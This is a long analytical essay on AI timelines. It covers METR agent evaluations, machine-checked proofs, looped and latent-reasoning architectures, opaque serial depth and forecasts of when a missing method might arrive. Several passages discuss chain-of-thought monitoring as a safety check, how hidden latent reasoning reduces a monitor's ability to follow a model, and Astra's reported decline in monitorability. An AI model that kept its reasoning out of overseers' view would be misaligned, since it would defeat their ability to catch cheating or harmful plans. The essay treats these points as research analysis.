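The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains how METR compared agents with human researchers. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which it and the researchers would achieve the same improvement. On a smaller budget, the agent would achieve more. METR let each model spend up to $10,000 and estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

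The agents can time every change they make, so vague goals and slow feedback can't be the cause here. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle but regarded most of them as parameter tweaking. That again looks more like a shortage of ideas than an inability to carry out steps.

However, the agents started from the 78th record, after people had found the easier gains, and METR's interviewees said they spent most of their own time on ideas that failed. Kirgis and colleagues also list an experiment by the company Prime Intellect in which agents searched NanoGPT training configurations on a large scale and reportedly beat its human baseline. A lack of originality may matter less when an agent can test enough ordinary ideas. METR did not test models released after Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, or people working with AI.

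### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

The companies' own records cover far more tasks than these experiments do. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses them to argue that charts of time horizons badly overstate what AI can do at work. He puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmark scores are roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict.

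OpenAI first published data of this kind in September. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably need. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group had needed at least one human intervention. Naam's figures come from OpenAI's November update, which used a revised method, and from a similar chart by Google. Google's chart covers only one period, so his claim about slow growth depends on OpenAI's data alone.

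Part of the gap comes from how each side measures human time. METR's task lengths reflect how long a generally skilled programmer takes, while a specialist can often finish much sooner. Naam acknowledges that this could account for a factor of up to ten. A full factor of ten would leave a gap of three or four times, about the same as the growth in METR's 50% horizon between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, which came out six months apart.

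An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to requests that nobody could fulfil. Under Ord's constant failure rate, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. If 15% of requests are impossible or too vague to fulfil, the 80% horizon drops to 5 minutes, although the agent is just as capable. Naam has raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and broken tools. He admits that the right correction is uncertain but doesn't think it would change his conclusions much.

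The strongest objection to his claim about growth is that the tasks are changing. OpenAI reports that researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level work. If they also delegate harder tasks of the same estimated length, the success rate for that length can stall even as the agents improve. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could bias the results in either direction.

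Naam is right that forecasters shouldn't treat benchmark horizons as the length of job a company can delegate to AI. But his numbers are poor evidence for a limit on iterative reasoning. GPT-5 could already carry out more than 1,000 simple dependent steps in one response, so long chains are an unlikely reason for failing one in five tasks that take a person 16 minutes. More plausible causes are instructions that omit context the researcher has in mind and internal systems the model has never seen.

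Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar division. Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but its judgement about which goals to pursue still has large gaps. That judgement may be improving. According to gentic.news's summary of the post, the best model's choice of the next step in a research session beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% the following April. But choosing a next step is much easier than deciding to abandon a project, which is where the agents in the shadow evaluation failed.

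### Faster progress with people in charge

METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, seems at first to contradict this. Overall, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, again with wide uncertainty. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration.

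The contradiction mostly disappears when people work with the AI, because an agent that chooses poor research directions can still save a great deal of time if a person chooses the directions instead. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, not by making fully autonomous contributions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that development could accelerate further by default.

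In informal Slack polls, staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, but even if the answer of 12 were accurate, the company as a whole might be moving only twice as fast. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and had no effect on the rest, all of the work together would take about half as long, and people would spend most of that time on the part AI had not sped up.

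The doubling also depends on models that outsiders can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes METR's report at length, notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had barely changed. This may be why Epoch's public index shows roughly steady progress over the same period.

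METR gives several reasons why it might have overestimated the acceleration, including that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to a normal pace look like acceleration. Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano trace much of the speedup to faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR also says it is less certain how far its estimate applies to broader and less well-specified tasks, on which the agents in the shadow evaluation did badly.

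However, some growth rates had recently risen further, so METR may have underestimated the acceleration. METR judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power and data, and saw no evidence of any that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This finding carries weight against the view that an architectural limit will soon stall the field, because METR saw internal company data that no other outsider has seen. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and says it is not confident in its current view.

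McCandlish defends Anthropic's redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. Mowshowitz suspects that the hidden case is stronger than the published one. METR is more guarded, saying that much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, according to the German translation reproduced in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

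For a timeline, the report therefore matters mainly because it weakens the inference from "agents cannot do research alone" to "progress will slow". It suggests that companies can keep improving their models for some time, and even faster than before, without agents having the judgement they lacked in the shadow evaluation. It doesn't show that agents have since acquired that judgement.

### Very long proofs

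Mathematics is the clearest test of long chains of reasoning, because one false step can ruin a proof. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes a series of announcements in November 2026. The table covers the four largest.

| Claim | What people contributed | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|
| A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician affiliated with Anthropic, worked with Claude for about six weeks | Lean, a proof checker; the organisations behind Lean and its main library; independent checks by Andrew Sutherland of MIT and others |
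| Proofs that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, differ | Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs; Claude wrote Anthropic's paper | Lean checked the proofs; in Anthropic's case, only AI readers judged whether the formal statements matched the intended claims |
| A step towards defining the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid | The physicist Nathaniel Craig supplied a strategy, and GPT-6 Astra led the detailed proof work | Lean formalisations accompanied the proof work |
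| A quantum theory of gravity | The physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran worked with Astra, using about 400 million tokens | Nobody has verified it, and physicists dispute it |

VentureBeat also mentions OpenAI's September announcement about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, but describes it only as a claim.

In Lean, the model writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones. If the kernel rejects a step, the model can try again. Once the kernel accepts a result, later parts of the proof can rely on it without repeating the argument. Lean therefore supplies the error-checking that LeCun's formula leaves out, and its files serve as a memory that doesn't decay.

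The first version of the Riemann proof had about 17 million lines in some 175,000 files. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing a fatal mistake and nothing caught these mistakes, the chance that the whole proof was sound would be about 1 in 24 million. Because the kernel catches mistakes, the model can make them much more often than that and still finish with a valid proof.

The line count exaggerates how hard the reasoning was. Luke Sernau and collaborators have rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Many lines in a large proof also don't depend on each other, so the length of the longest dependent chain can't be determined from file size. Even after generous allowance for both points, a proof of this size is hard to reconcile with the idea that accumulated errors put long reasoning out of reach of current architectures.

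It is much harder to say how much of the reasoning was Claude's. VentureBeat calls the work a collaboration, and a mathematician who spends six weeks choosing which routes to pursue supplies the judgement that the agents in the shadow evaluation lacked. VentureBeat says of the November results in general that people still set the agenda and provide the initial strategies.

Lean also can't check whether a formal statement captures its intended meaning. The risk is small for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement matches one that mathematicians had already vetted for Lean's main library. It is larger for VP and VNP until human experts have examined the definitions. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, still lists the problem as open, since ordinary peer review takes much longer than a machine check. VentureBeat relies partly on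 Wikipedia for the record of the machine checks.

The Riemann proof could become strong evidence against the concept version of the claim, but it isn't yet. Alpöge released it without a conventional paper, and readable explanations have only begun to appear. If they show that Claude introduced a new idea, and other mathematicians then use it, it will be hard to argue that models can't form lasting concepts. If the proof turns out to combine known techniques on an enormous scale, Chollet could still say the model assembled programs it already had.

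The physics results show how much performance depends on the checker. Craig describes the grid result as "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice", with major questions still open. Chandrasekaran's 83-page gravity preprint reproduces a known formula for black hole entropy, but that agreement doesn't establish that the theory is true, and a proof checker could at most confirm that its mathematics is consistent with its assumptions. A forecaster whose definition of AGI requires original work in fields like physics should give the two rejected papers more weight than the Riemann proof, even though two papers are a small sample.

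## Experiments with models that loop internally

A model can make up for its fixed number of layers by writing down intermediate results. A more direct remedy is to let it compute for longer before it writes each token. If shallow passes were what limited language models, models built this way should reason much better than ordinary ones trained with the same amount of compute.

### How a looped model works

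An ordinary transformer sends its numbers up through the layers once. A looped model sends them through some of the layers repeatedly:

1. A few input layers run once and turn the prompt into lists of numbers, e.
2. A block of middle layers, R, combines e with the model's current state to produce a new state, s_i = R(e, s_(i−1)). The starting state, s_0, can be random numbers.
3. The same block, with the same weights, runs again on the new state. After r passes, a stopping rule ends the loop.
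4. A few output layers turn the last state into a probability for every possible next token.

Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025) built the best-known early example, Huginn, and described it in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has two input layers, a block of four layers that runs r times, and two output layers, so its depth is 2 + 4r + 2. With 32 passes, the depth is 132 layers, although the model stores weights for only eight.

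The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of passes. Huginn can also compare its predictions after successive passes and stop once they barely change. Other models have a small component, trained for the purpose, that determines whether to continue.

The block must work at many depths, so the training software randomly varies r, the number of passes. The Decoder's *Huginn* reports that the model trained with anywhere from one to 64 passes, mostly at the lower end. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) shows that developers can adapt an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. That project split a model with a billion parameters into input layers, a shared block and output layers, then continued training it with varying numbers of passes.

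In a looped model, the extra computation happens within one token, and later tokens can read the results only through the usual attention mechanism. Another kind of latent reasoning replaces the written chain. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Shibo Hao and colleagues, 2024) presents Coconut, which feeds the model's final internal state back in as the next input instead of first converting it to a token. The state is a long list of numbers, so it can carry more than a single word can, including several candidate answers at once.

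Hao and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems, it scored 34.1% with latent steps, 42.9% with written steps and 16.5% with neither. On ProsQA, a test of finding a path through logical statements, it scored 97.0% with latent steps and 77.5% with written ones. But it scored 98.2% when trained to drop its written steps and answer at once. ProsQA evidently does not need a long computation, latent or written, so the higher latent score is not clear evidence for latent reasoning.

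### Small networks that solve hard Sudokus

The most striking results come from tiny networks, each trained on one kind of puzzle. In 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at the company Sapient Intelligence published the *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (HRM). It has 27 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a network learns, while large language models have many billions. One block of the network updates quickly and another slowly. An outer loop runs the pair up to 16 times, each time continuing from where the last run ended.

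Later that year, *Less is More* by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung simplified the design. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) runs a single two-layer network repeatedly. The table shows the scores these two papers reported, alongside those of an ordinary network that was trained on the same data but answered in one pass.

| | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
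| One pass | 27 million | 0% | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 5–7 million | 87.4% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |

Sudoku-Extreme is a collection of very hard Sudokus. Sapient also tested three leading language models on it, o3-mini-high, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, and all of them scored 0%. This comparison is unfair, although people often cite it as proof that transformers can't reason. Sapient trained HRM on about 1,000 Sudokus, plus variants made by relabelling digits and rearranging rows, and this HRM can do nothing else. The language models had no special training on Sudokus and no tools. The one-pass network's 0% is better evidence, because that network had the same training as HRM. It shows that iteration matters a great deal for hard Sudokus, as the depth version predicts.

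ARC Prize tested HRM on its own hidden puzzles in August 2025 and measured 32% on ARC-AGI-1. It then removed components one at a time. Replacing the two-speed design with an ordinary transformer of the same size changed the score by only about five points, while one extra round of refinement in the outer loop added about 13. So the gain came from feeding a draft answer back in and improving it, which an ordinary transformer can also do.

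ARC Prize also found that HRM learned little that carried over between puzzles. When it trained only on the demonstrations for the puzzles it would be tested on, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% on the same puzzles after full training. TRM's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2 was remarkable for such a small network, but OpenAI has since reported 95.0% for Astra, a general model. These experiments show that looping can make a small network good at search, but they provide very little evidence about when a general system will arrive.

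### Looped language models

Huginn, a general language model with 3.5 billion parameters, solved about 42% of GSM8k under lenient marking when its block ran 32 times, and almost nothing when the block ran once. That contrast exaggerates the benefit of looping, because Huginn was trained mainly with many passes and wasn't trained to perform well with one. Comparing it with other models is more useful. The Decoder reports that Huginn did better at mathematics than several open models with twice as many parameters and more training data, though its absolute performance was unremarkable.

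Ouro, which Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues released later in 2025, uses only four passes. Its larger version has 2.6 billion parameters and matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion on many benchmarks. But four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much computation as one pass through 10 billion, so most of the saving was in memory, because the computer has fewer weights to store and move.

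The evidence is less clear on whether looping beats adding layers at equal computation. The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* describes an experiment by a German team with models of about 200 million parameters. Each of 12 layers could repeat itself up to three times, with a learned stopping rule. On mathematics, the looped model scored 22% higher than the same model without loops and 6.4% higher than an ordinary 36-layer model that used as much computation. Looping barely improved scores on everyday knowledge, and raising the limit on repeats lowered them slightly.

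That makes sense, because repeated computation can work out the consequences of what a model knows but can't supply a missing fact. The team recovered some of the knowledge by adding memory banks. The tradeoff may be worse for a general system than for mathematics. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post, cites a result in which running a block twice was equivalent to having about 1.38 times as many parameters. Doubling the passes through most of a model nearly doubles its computation, so by that figure looping is worthwhile only when memory is scarcer than compute.

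More passes don't reliably improve performance, either. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes "unreliable scaling behavior" in modern looped models, and Ouro is an especially clear example. When a block keeps processing its own output, small inaccuracies can build up because there is no written token to round them off. This is the error version of the claim, applied to steps inside the network.

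*Loop the Loopies!* (2026) lists many attempts at a fix, including random stopping during training and training methods that reduce the drift. The forum post's survey of this work suggests that larger models have used fewer passes: 32 on average for Huginn, four for Ouro and two for the 20-billion-parameter Loopie. An AI model wrote that survey, and the post's author had not read most of the papers, but the trend is consistent with the compute that extra passes require. If hundreds of passes made a general model far more capable, one would expect larger models to use more of them.

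### Counting the steps nobody can read

A looped model can do as long a calculation between tokens as a deeper ordinary model, so counting stored layers doesn't compare them fairly. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed a common measure, opaque serial depth, in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. It is the length of the longest calculation a system can perform without an intermediate step that a person can read.

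They calculate the number by breaking the network into very simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and counting the longest sequence that must run in order. Adding up n numbers in pairs takes about log2(n) operations in sequence. A neuron with four inputs, for example, multiplies each input by a weight (1), adds the four products (2) and applies a simple function to the sum (1), for a depth of 4. The count restarts at every readable token.

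For Google's open Gemma 3 models, the depth is at most 4,490 for the version with one billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. Someone may lower these bounds by finding a shallower circuit for the same function. Depth here means serial arithmetic operations rather than steps of thought. The strongest models Greenblatt tested could rarely link more than three facts without writing, so thousands of these operations evidently produce only a few steps of that kind.

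The measure is most useful for comparing designs. The table applies the formulas of Brown-Cohen and colleagues to a model roughly the shape of the largest Gemma 3, with 62 layers, 5,000 numbers per token (D) and 131,072 tokens (T). The row for a looped model extends their method. The numbers leave out constant factors, so only their ratios are meaningful.

| Design | How the depth grows | Relative depth |
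|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer with L layers | L × (log T + log D) | 1,800 |
| The same, with every layer run twice | 2L × (log T + log D) | 3,600 |
| Recurrent network carrying a state from token to token | (L + T) × log D | 1.6 million |
| Latent chain of thought with 1,000 steps | 1,000 × L × (log T + log D) | 1.8 million |
| Unreadable memory kept between tasks | No fixed limit | – |

Looping twice is therefore a small change compared with a long latent chain. The table gives the worst case for recurrent networks. Many modern ones use simple updates that software can merge in pairs, which makes them much shallower. The table also assumes that nobody can read a latent chain, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether anyone can.

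The last row is relevant to the concept version. A system that stored its own internal states and kept building on them could develop ideas over months without ever putting them into words. None of the looped models described here does this.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* makes the measure more specific and supports a proposal that AI companies disclose how much hidden reasoning their designs allow, which outsiders now usually have to guess.

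### Why most models still write their steps

One reason is the computing resources that training requires. *Solve the Loop* (2026) says looped language models tend to need substantially more computation to train than comparable ordinary ones, and cites a paper in which a looped model needed as much as an ordinary model ten times larger. Training has to trace each error back through every pass to adjust the weights, and storing the intermediate numbers can fill the chips' memory. *Solve the Loop* also describes models that reason internally as fragile and hard to train.

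Latent chains like Coconut's also lose much of the parallel training that makes transformers well suited to modern chips, because the model has to produce each chain one step at a time. Looped transformers avoid most of this problem by looping each token separately, which probably explains why they have reached commercial use sooner. Their passes still run in order, but each pass can process thousands of tokens at once.

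Written reasoning also works well, and training data gives it an early advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* points out that models learn to think in text partly by reading people who do so, and that no comparable record of human thought exists in the form of a model's internal numbers. The essay adds that, on a fixed budget, more computation per token means fewer tokens, so a company will stop adding passes once another written step would help more.

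Developers also lose a safety check when reasoning is hidden, because they read chains of thought to catch models that cheat or plan something harmful. According to TNW, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere published a joint paper in July 2025 calling this monitoring a new and fragile opportunity for safety. Developers could delay deep internal loops to preserve it. The delay would slow progress towards AGI only if written steps turned out to be inadequate, and a company that believed they were would have a strong reason to stop holding back.

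### What companies have disclosed

Z.ai, a Chinese company, has been the most open about its work on looping. Inc. Russia reports that its flagship model, GLM-5.4, runs 28 layers of an existing base model, GLM-5, twice. Z.ai added the loop through further training. In the company's own tests, the gains were largest in mathematics, science and long texts, and on some benchmarks the model needed 10% to 14% fewer tokens of written reasoning. Z.ai plans a much larger looped model and is studying how to give hard problems more passes than easy ones.

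A saving of 10% to 14% suggests that two passes replace only a small part of the written chain of reasoning. These are company figures for one model, but they don't seem to show that looping removes a barrier.

Less is public about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Information first reported in early September 2026 that the model uses looping. Kahn (2026) writes in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI used the technique for part of the model, which can make it cheaper to run. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said that the depth of Astra's calculation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". But he did not describe the design, and the Korean outlet SBS News noted after the launch that OpenAI had not plainly said Astra uses a looped transformer.

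If Pachocki's statement is right, a very deep loop can't explain Astra's results. But even a modest increase in depth might affect what the model can do without writing out its reasoning. The forum post's author, drawing on earlier research, estimates that about 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of problem a model could solve without a chain of thought. On that estimate, doubling the layers would lengthen it about sixfold, which would raise the three and a half minutes Greenblatt measured for Claude Opus 4.5 to roughly 22. The author isn't confident in the estimate and expects loops to help less than new layers.

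According to SBS News, OpenAI's data show that Astra often writes a much shorter chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol, or none at all. The model's documentation, quoted by The Stack, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well a monitor can follow its reasoning. Looping could explain this, but Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical explainers on language models, argues that simply making a model larger would have the same effect.

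OpenAI has given different accounts of what caused the decrease. Gizmodo reports that Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher there, attributed it to more capable models and not to changes in architecture. A later OpenAI study covered the models from GPT-5 to Astra, and Inc. Russia's summary lists architectural decisions among the causes, along with greater ability, training methods and the wish to save computation. Nobody outside the company can yet tell how much each of these contributed.

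Ryan Greenblatt has raised the possibility that OpenAI has trained a model whose number of passes is set low for now but is easy to increase. If performance kept rising with more passes, timelines that assume today's depth would be too long. The published experiments give little reason to expect that, because gains tend to level off or reverse. But academic models are small, and how looping behaves at Astra's scale isn't public.

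Other leading companies have disclosed even less. Mynet, a Turkish outlet relaying reports by TechCrunch and The Information, says that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed the technique, but this isn't evidence that either has used it in a released model.

By December 2026 one company had openly put a looped transformer into its flagship, and according to credible reports another had done so in part. This was less than two years after Huginn, which counts against assuming that a remedy for fixed depth must take decades to reach products. The modest gains from looping also weaken the case for longer forecasts, because they suggest that fixed depth is probably not the main thing separating current models from AGI.

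### Companies selling an alternative

Some researchers want to replace much more than the fixed number of layers. Yann LeCun has left Meta and started AMI Labs, and Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes his plan. Its core is JEPA, a design that compresses its observations into a summary and predicts how that summary will change, rather than predicting every word or pixel. A second system would act, observe the consequences and learn from them. In an early demonstration at Meta, a robot using one version of JEPA moved objects it had not seen before.

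Other start-ups are pursuing similar world models or reinforcement learning without human-written training data, and at least one won't say what it is doing. Google DeepMind, one of the leading companies, is also building world models. Transformer, a news site, finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Investors' willingness to fund alternatives shows that they see a chance of a large return, not that the current approach will fail.

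The commercial interest is most obvious in TechRadar's opinion piece *What Sudoku reveals about the limits of LLMs*, written by the chief executive of Pathway, which is developing a rival architecture called Dragon Hatchling. The article uses Sapient's 0% scores to argue that transformers can't hold several possibilities open or return from a dead end without putting every thought into words. Sapient was also promoting its own design, and the scores are for models from early 2025.

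Pathway's article doesn't count it as reasoning when a model writes a program that solves the Sudoku, but this distinction matters as little for a forecast based on useful work as it did with the Tower of Hanoi. The objection is stronger for problems with rules too vague to turn into code, such as weighing conflicting legal precedents. The article gives no results for Pathway's own architecture on such problems.

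Serial depth is also not LeCun's main complaint. Transformer's writer passed a driving test after little more than 50 hours of practice, while Waymo's software has driven more than 200 million miles. If the missing ability is learning a lot from a little experience, extra passes through frozen layers won't provide it, and whether looped models succeed is weak evidence about how long AMI Labs will need.

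## How long a missing method would delay AGI

Suppose today's models lack something AGI needs, and larger models, better training and better harnesses won't supply it. The delay then depends on how long researchers take to find the missing method and build it into a large system. People who make the objection often don't estimate that time, and go straight from "language models can't do it" to "AGI is decades away".

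Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged that jump in May 2026 in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He lists the landmarks that led to today's models: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and long chains of thought in 2024. He then asks which of these AGI will still use. If AGI will use deep learning but not transformers, as LeCun expects, the missing method is about as big a change as the transformer was. The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote, so he guesses that the missing method will take nine more years. For a change as big as deep learning, which was 16 years old, he guesses 16.

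He bases both guesses on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a long time will probably last about as long again. But his argument depends more on the chance that the new method arrives early, which he puts at 25% within three years in the first case and 25% within five in the second. Someone who considers language models a dead end should therefore still take seriously the possibility of a breakthrough by about 2030.

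### The waiting-time rule

His numbers match a simple formula. If a method has stood for a years, the chance that its successor arrives within t more years is

P(t) = t / (t + a).

The formula assumes that today is a random moment in the period when the method is dominant. If that period lasts L years and a years have already passed, the fraction a/L is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The successor arrives within t years if L is at most a + t, which means that a/L is at least a/(a + t). The probability of that is 1 − a/(a + t), or t/(t + a).

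The table shows the wait in years from 2026, depending on which past change the missing method resembles in size.

| Last change of that size | a | 25% chance by | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chains of thought, 2024 | 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 6 |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5.3 | 16 | 48 |
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 | 20 | 59 | 177 |

Alexander emphasises the 25% column, but the same formula gives a one-in-four chance that the transformer's successor takes more than 27 years and a one-in-ten chance that it takes more than 81. Very long waits are likely enough to make the average wait infinite, so only medians and other percentiles are usable.

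"Nine more years" can also mean either the average or the median remaining wait. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long traces of alien technology might last, defines the law in terms of the average remaining lifetime, which it assumes is proportional to age. If nine years is the average wait, the chance of still waiting after t years is (9/(9 + t))². The median wait is then 3.7 years, and the 25% point is 1.4 years. Alexander's 25% points show that he treats nine years as the median.

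### What the rule leaves out

As the table shows, the estimate depends almost entirely on the starting date, which the rule doesn't provide. To choose one, forecasters have to decide how much of the current approach AGI will keep, which is what they disagreed about in the first place. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, an earlier exchange with Alexander, Marcus answered "Probably so". Alexander takes him to want deep learning combined with something else, which has no obvious starting date.

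History can't confirm the rule either. Alexander's list has only three gaps between changes at least as big as the transformer. The first lasted 8 to 17 years (he dates the earliest neural networks only to the 1950s), and the other two lasted 43 and 7 years. In 1970 the rule would have given a median of 3 years until the next such change, which took 40. In 2005 it would have given 38 years, and the change came in 5. The rule's median is too short during the first half of any gap and too long during the second, so it will be wrong in each direction equally often, however long the gaps are.

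*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* criticises the rule for ignoring what people know about the thing in question. Someone predicting how long a new play will run can do better than the rule by considering when the reviews appear, how long the producer will cover losses and when the star will want to leave. The rule amounts to assuming that something T years old has a 1/T chance per year of ending. Under that assumption, the transformer's chance of being replaced would be about 11% a year at age nine and half that at age 18.

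AI research effort has grown very quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that it doubles every three years and that the rule applies to accumulated effort instead of years. Most of the effort since 2017 would then be recent, and researchers would match that total in another 2.7 years. The median wait would fall from nine years to 2.7, and the 25% point from three years to 1.1.

Alexander makes this point less strongly. He grants that the easiest discoveries come first, but says fields usually add researchers fast enough to keep the time between advances roughly constant. Because AI has grown unusually fast, he considers the rule an upper bound on the wait. But most of the new researchers are improving transformers, and Alexander says the leading companies won't risk pursuing a new approach while scaling still works. If so, there has been little serious searching in the nine years since 2017,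 and those years are weak evidence of how hard the next method is to find.

A new method also has to be scaled up. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander attributes most of that delay to building up scale. The data centres now exist, so a company that found a new method in 2030 could quickly train a very large model with it. This assumes the method runs well on chips bought for transformers, which it may not if it gives up some of the transformer's parallelism.

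### Continual learning as a candidate

The missing method that researchers name most often is continual learning. Andrew Lampinen's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) describes it as the ability to keep improving throughout a system's existence. Models with frozen weights lack this ability.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* collected opinions in early 2026 on how long this would take to fix. Dwarkesh Patel had called the problem a major bottleneck that would last more than a few years, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that it was serious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought it was easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, thought a solution was three to five big papers away. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expected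 further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a special method.

The technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. Training a network on new data tends to overwrite what it learned before, because that knowledge is stored across all its weights. Developers limit the damage by mixing old data with the new, or by freezing the model and training a small set of extra weights (a technique called LoRA), but neither method works well for large changes.

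Google's Nested Learning, published in November 2025, gives a model some layers that update quickly and others that update slowly. Its test model beat ordinary transformers on several benchmarks, but had at most 1.3 billion parameters. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, doubted that the method would be enough. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just made the model "forget a little bit less".

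It is hard to say whether Douglas's prediction has come true. According to *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, a 2026 conference paper, existing tests don't show whether a model has absorbed new information or merely memorised it. A model that had absorbed a fact would also revise old beliefs that conflict with it and combine it with what it has already learned.

The solution may be modest. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes rewarding a model for writing notes that help it with later tasks, while penalizing longer notes. The author hadn't tried this, but it resembles the training that companies already use to improve reasoning. If something like this works, the first row of the table applies, and the median wait is about two years.

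### The linear algebra experiment

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does, thinks notes can't be enough. In the discussion of his post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he imagines training a language model on text with all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, removed. He predicts that the model would fail if it were then given linear algebra textbooks in its prompt and asked hard questions that go beyond them.

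To understand a sentence about eigenvectors, a reader has to understand matrix multiplication, and before that, what a matrix is. A student learns these ideas over weeks, and her brain changes as she learns. The model's weights stay the same, so it has to make sense of all these ideas again in every forward pass, with a fixed number of layers. Byrnes argues that writing notes doesn't help, because the notes are about the same unfamiliar ideas and the next pass has to interpret them from the beginning too.

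This argument brings back the depth version of the claim to explain the concept version. The theorems on written steps don't refute it, because Byrnes accepts that a model with a chain of thought could imitate any computer but says it could do so without understanding what the computer was working out.

One commenter replied that a model could explain each new idea to itself in terms its early layers can process quickly, and that reinforcement learning could reward the explanations that work. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research requires learning anything as deep as linear algebra, since the field already has most of the concepts it needs. Another commenter pointed to work by the company Sakana on a network that takes a document and immediately produces LoRA weights for it, which could move what a model learns from its prompt into its weights. Byrnes doesn't count this as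 real continual learning.

Byrnes's prediction is plausible but untested. He says nobody has run his experiment, which is to train a capable model on data that excludes a whole field of mathematics. Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against him, because the model worked out unfamiliar rules and used them without any change to its weights. But his argument is about ideas that build on one another through many layers, unlike the rules of a small game.

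### One missing idea or several

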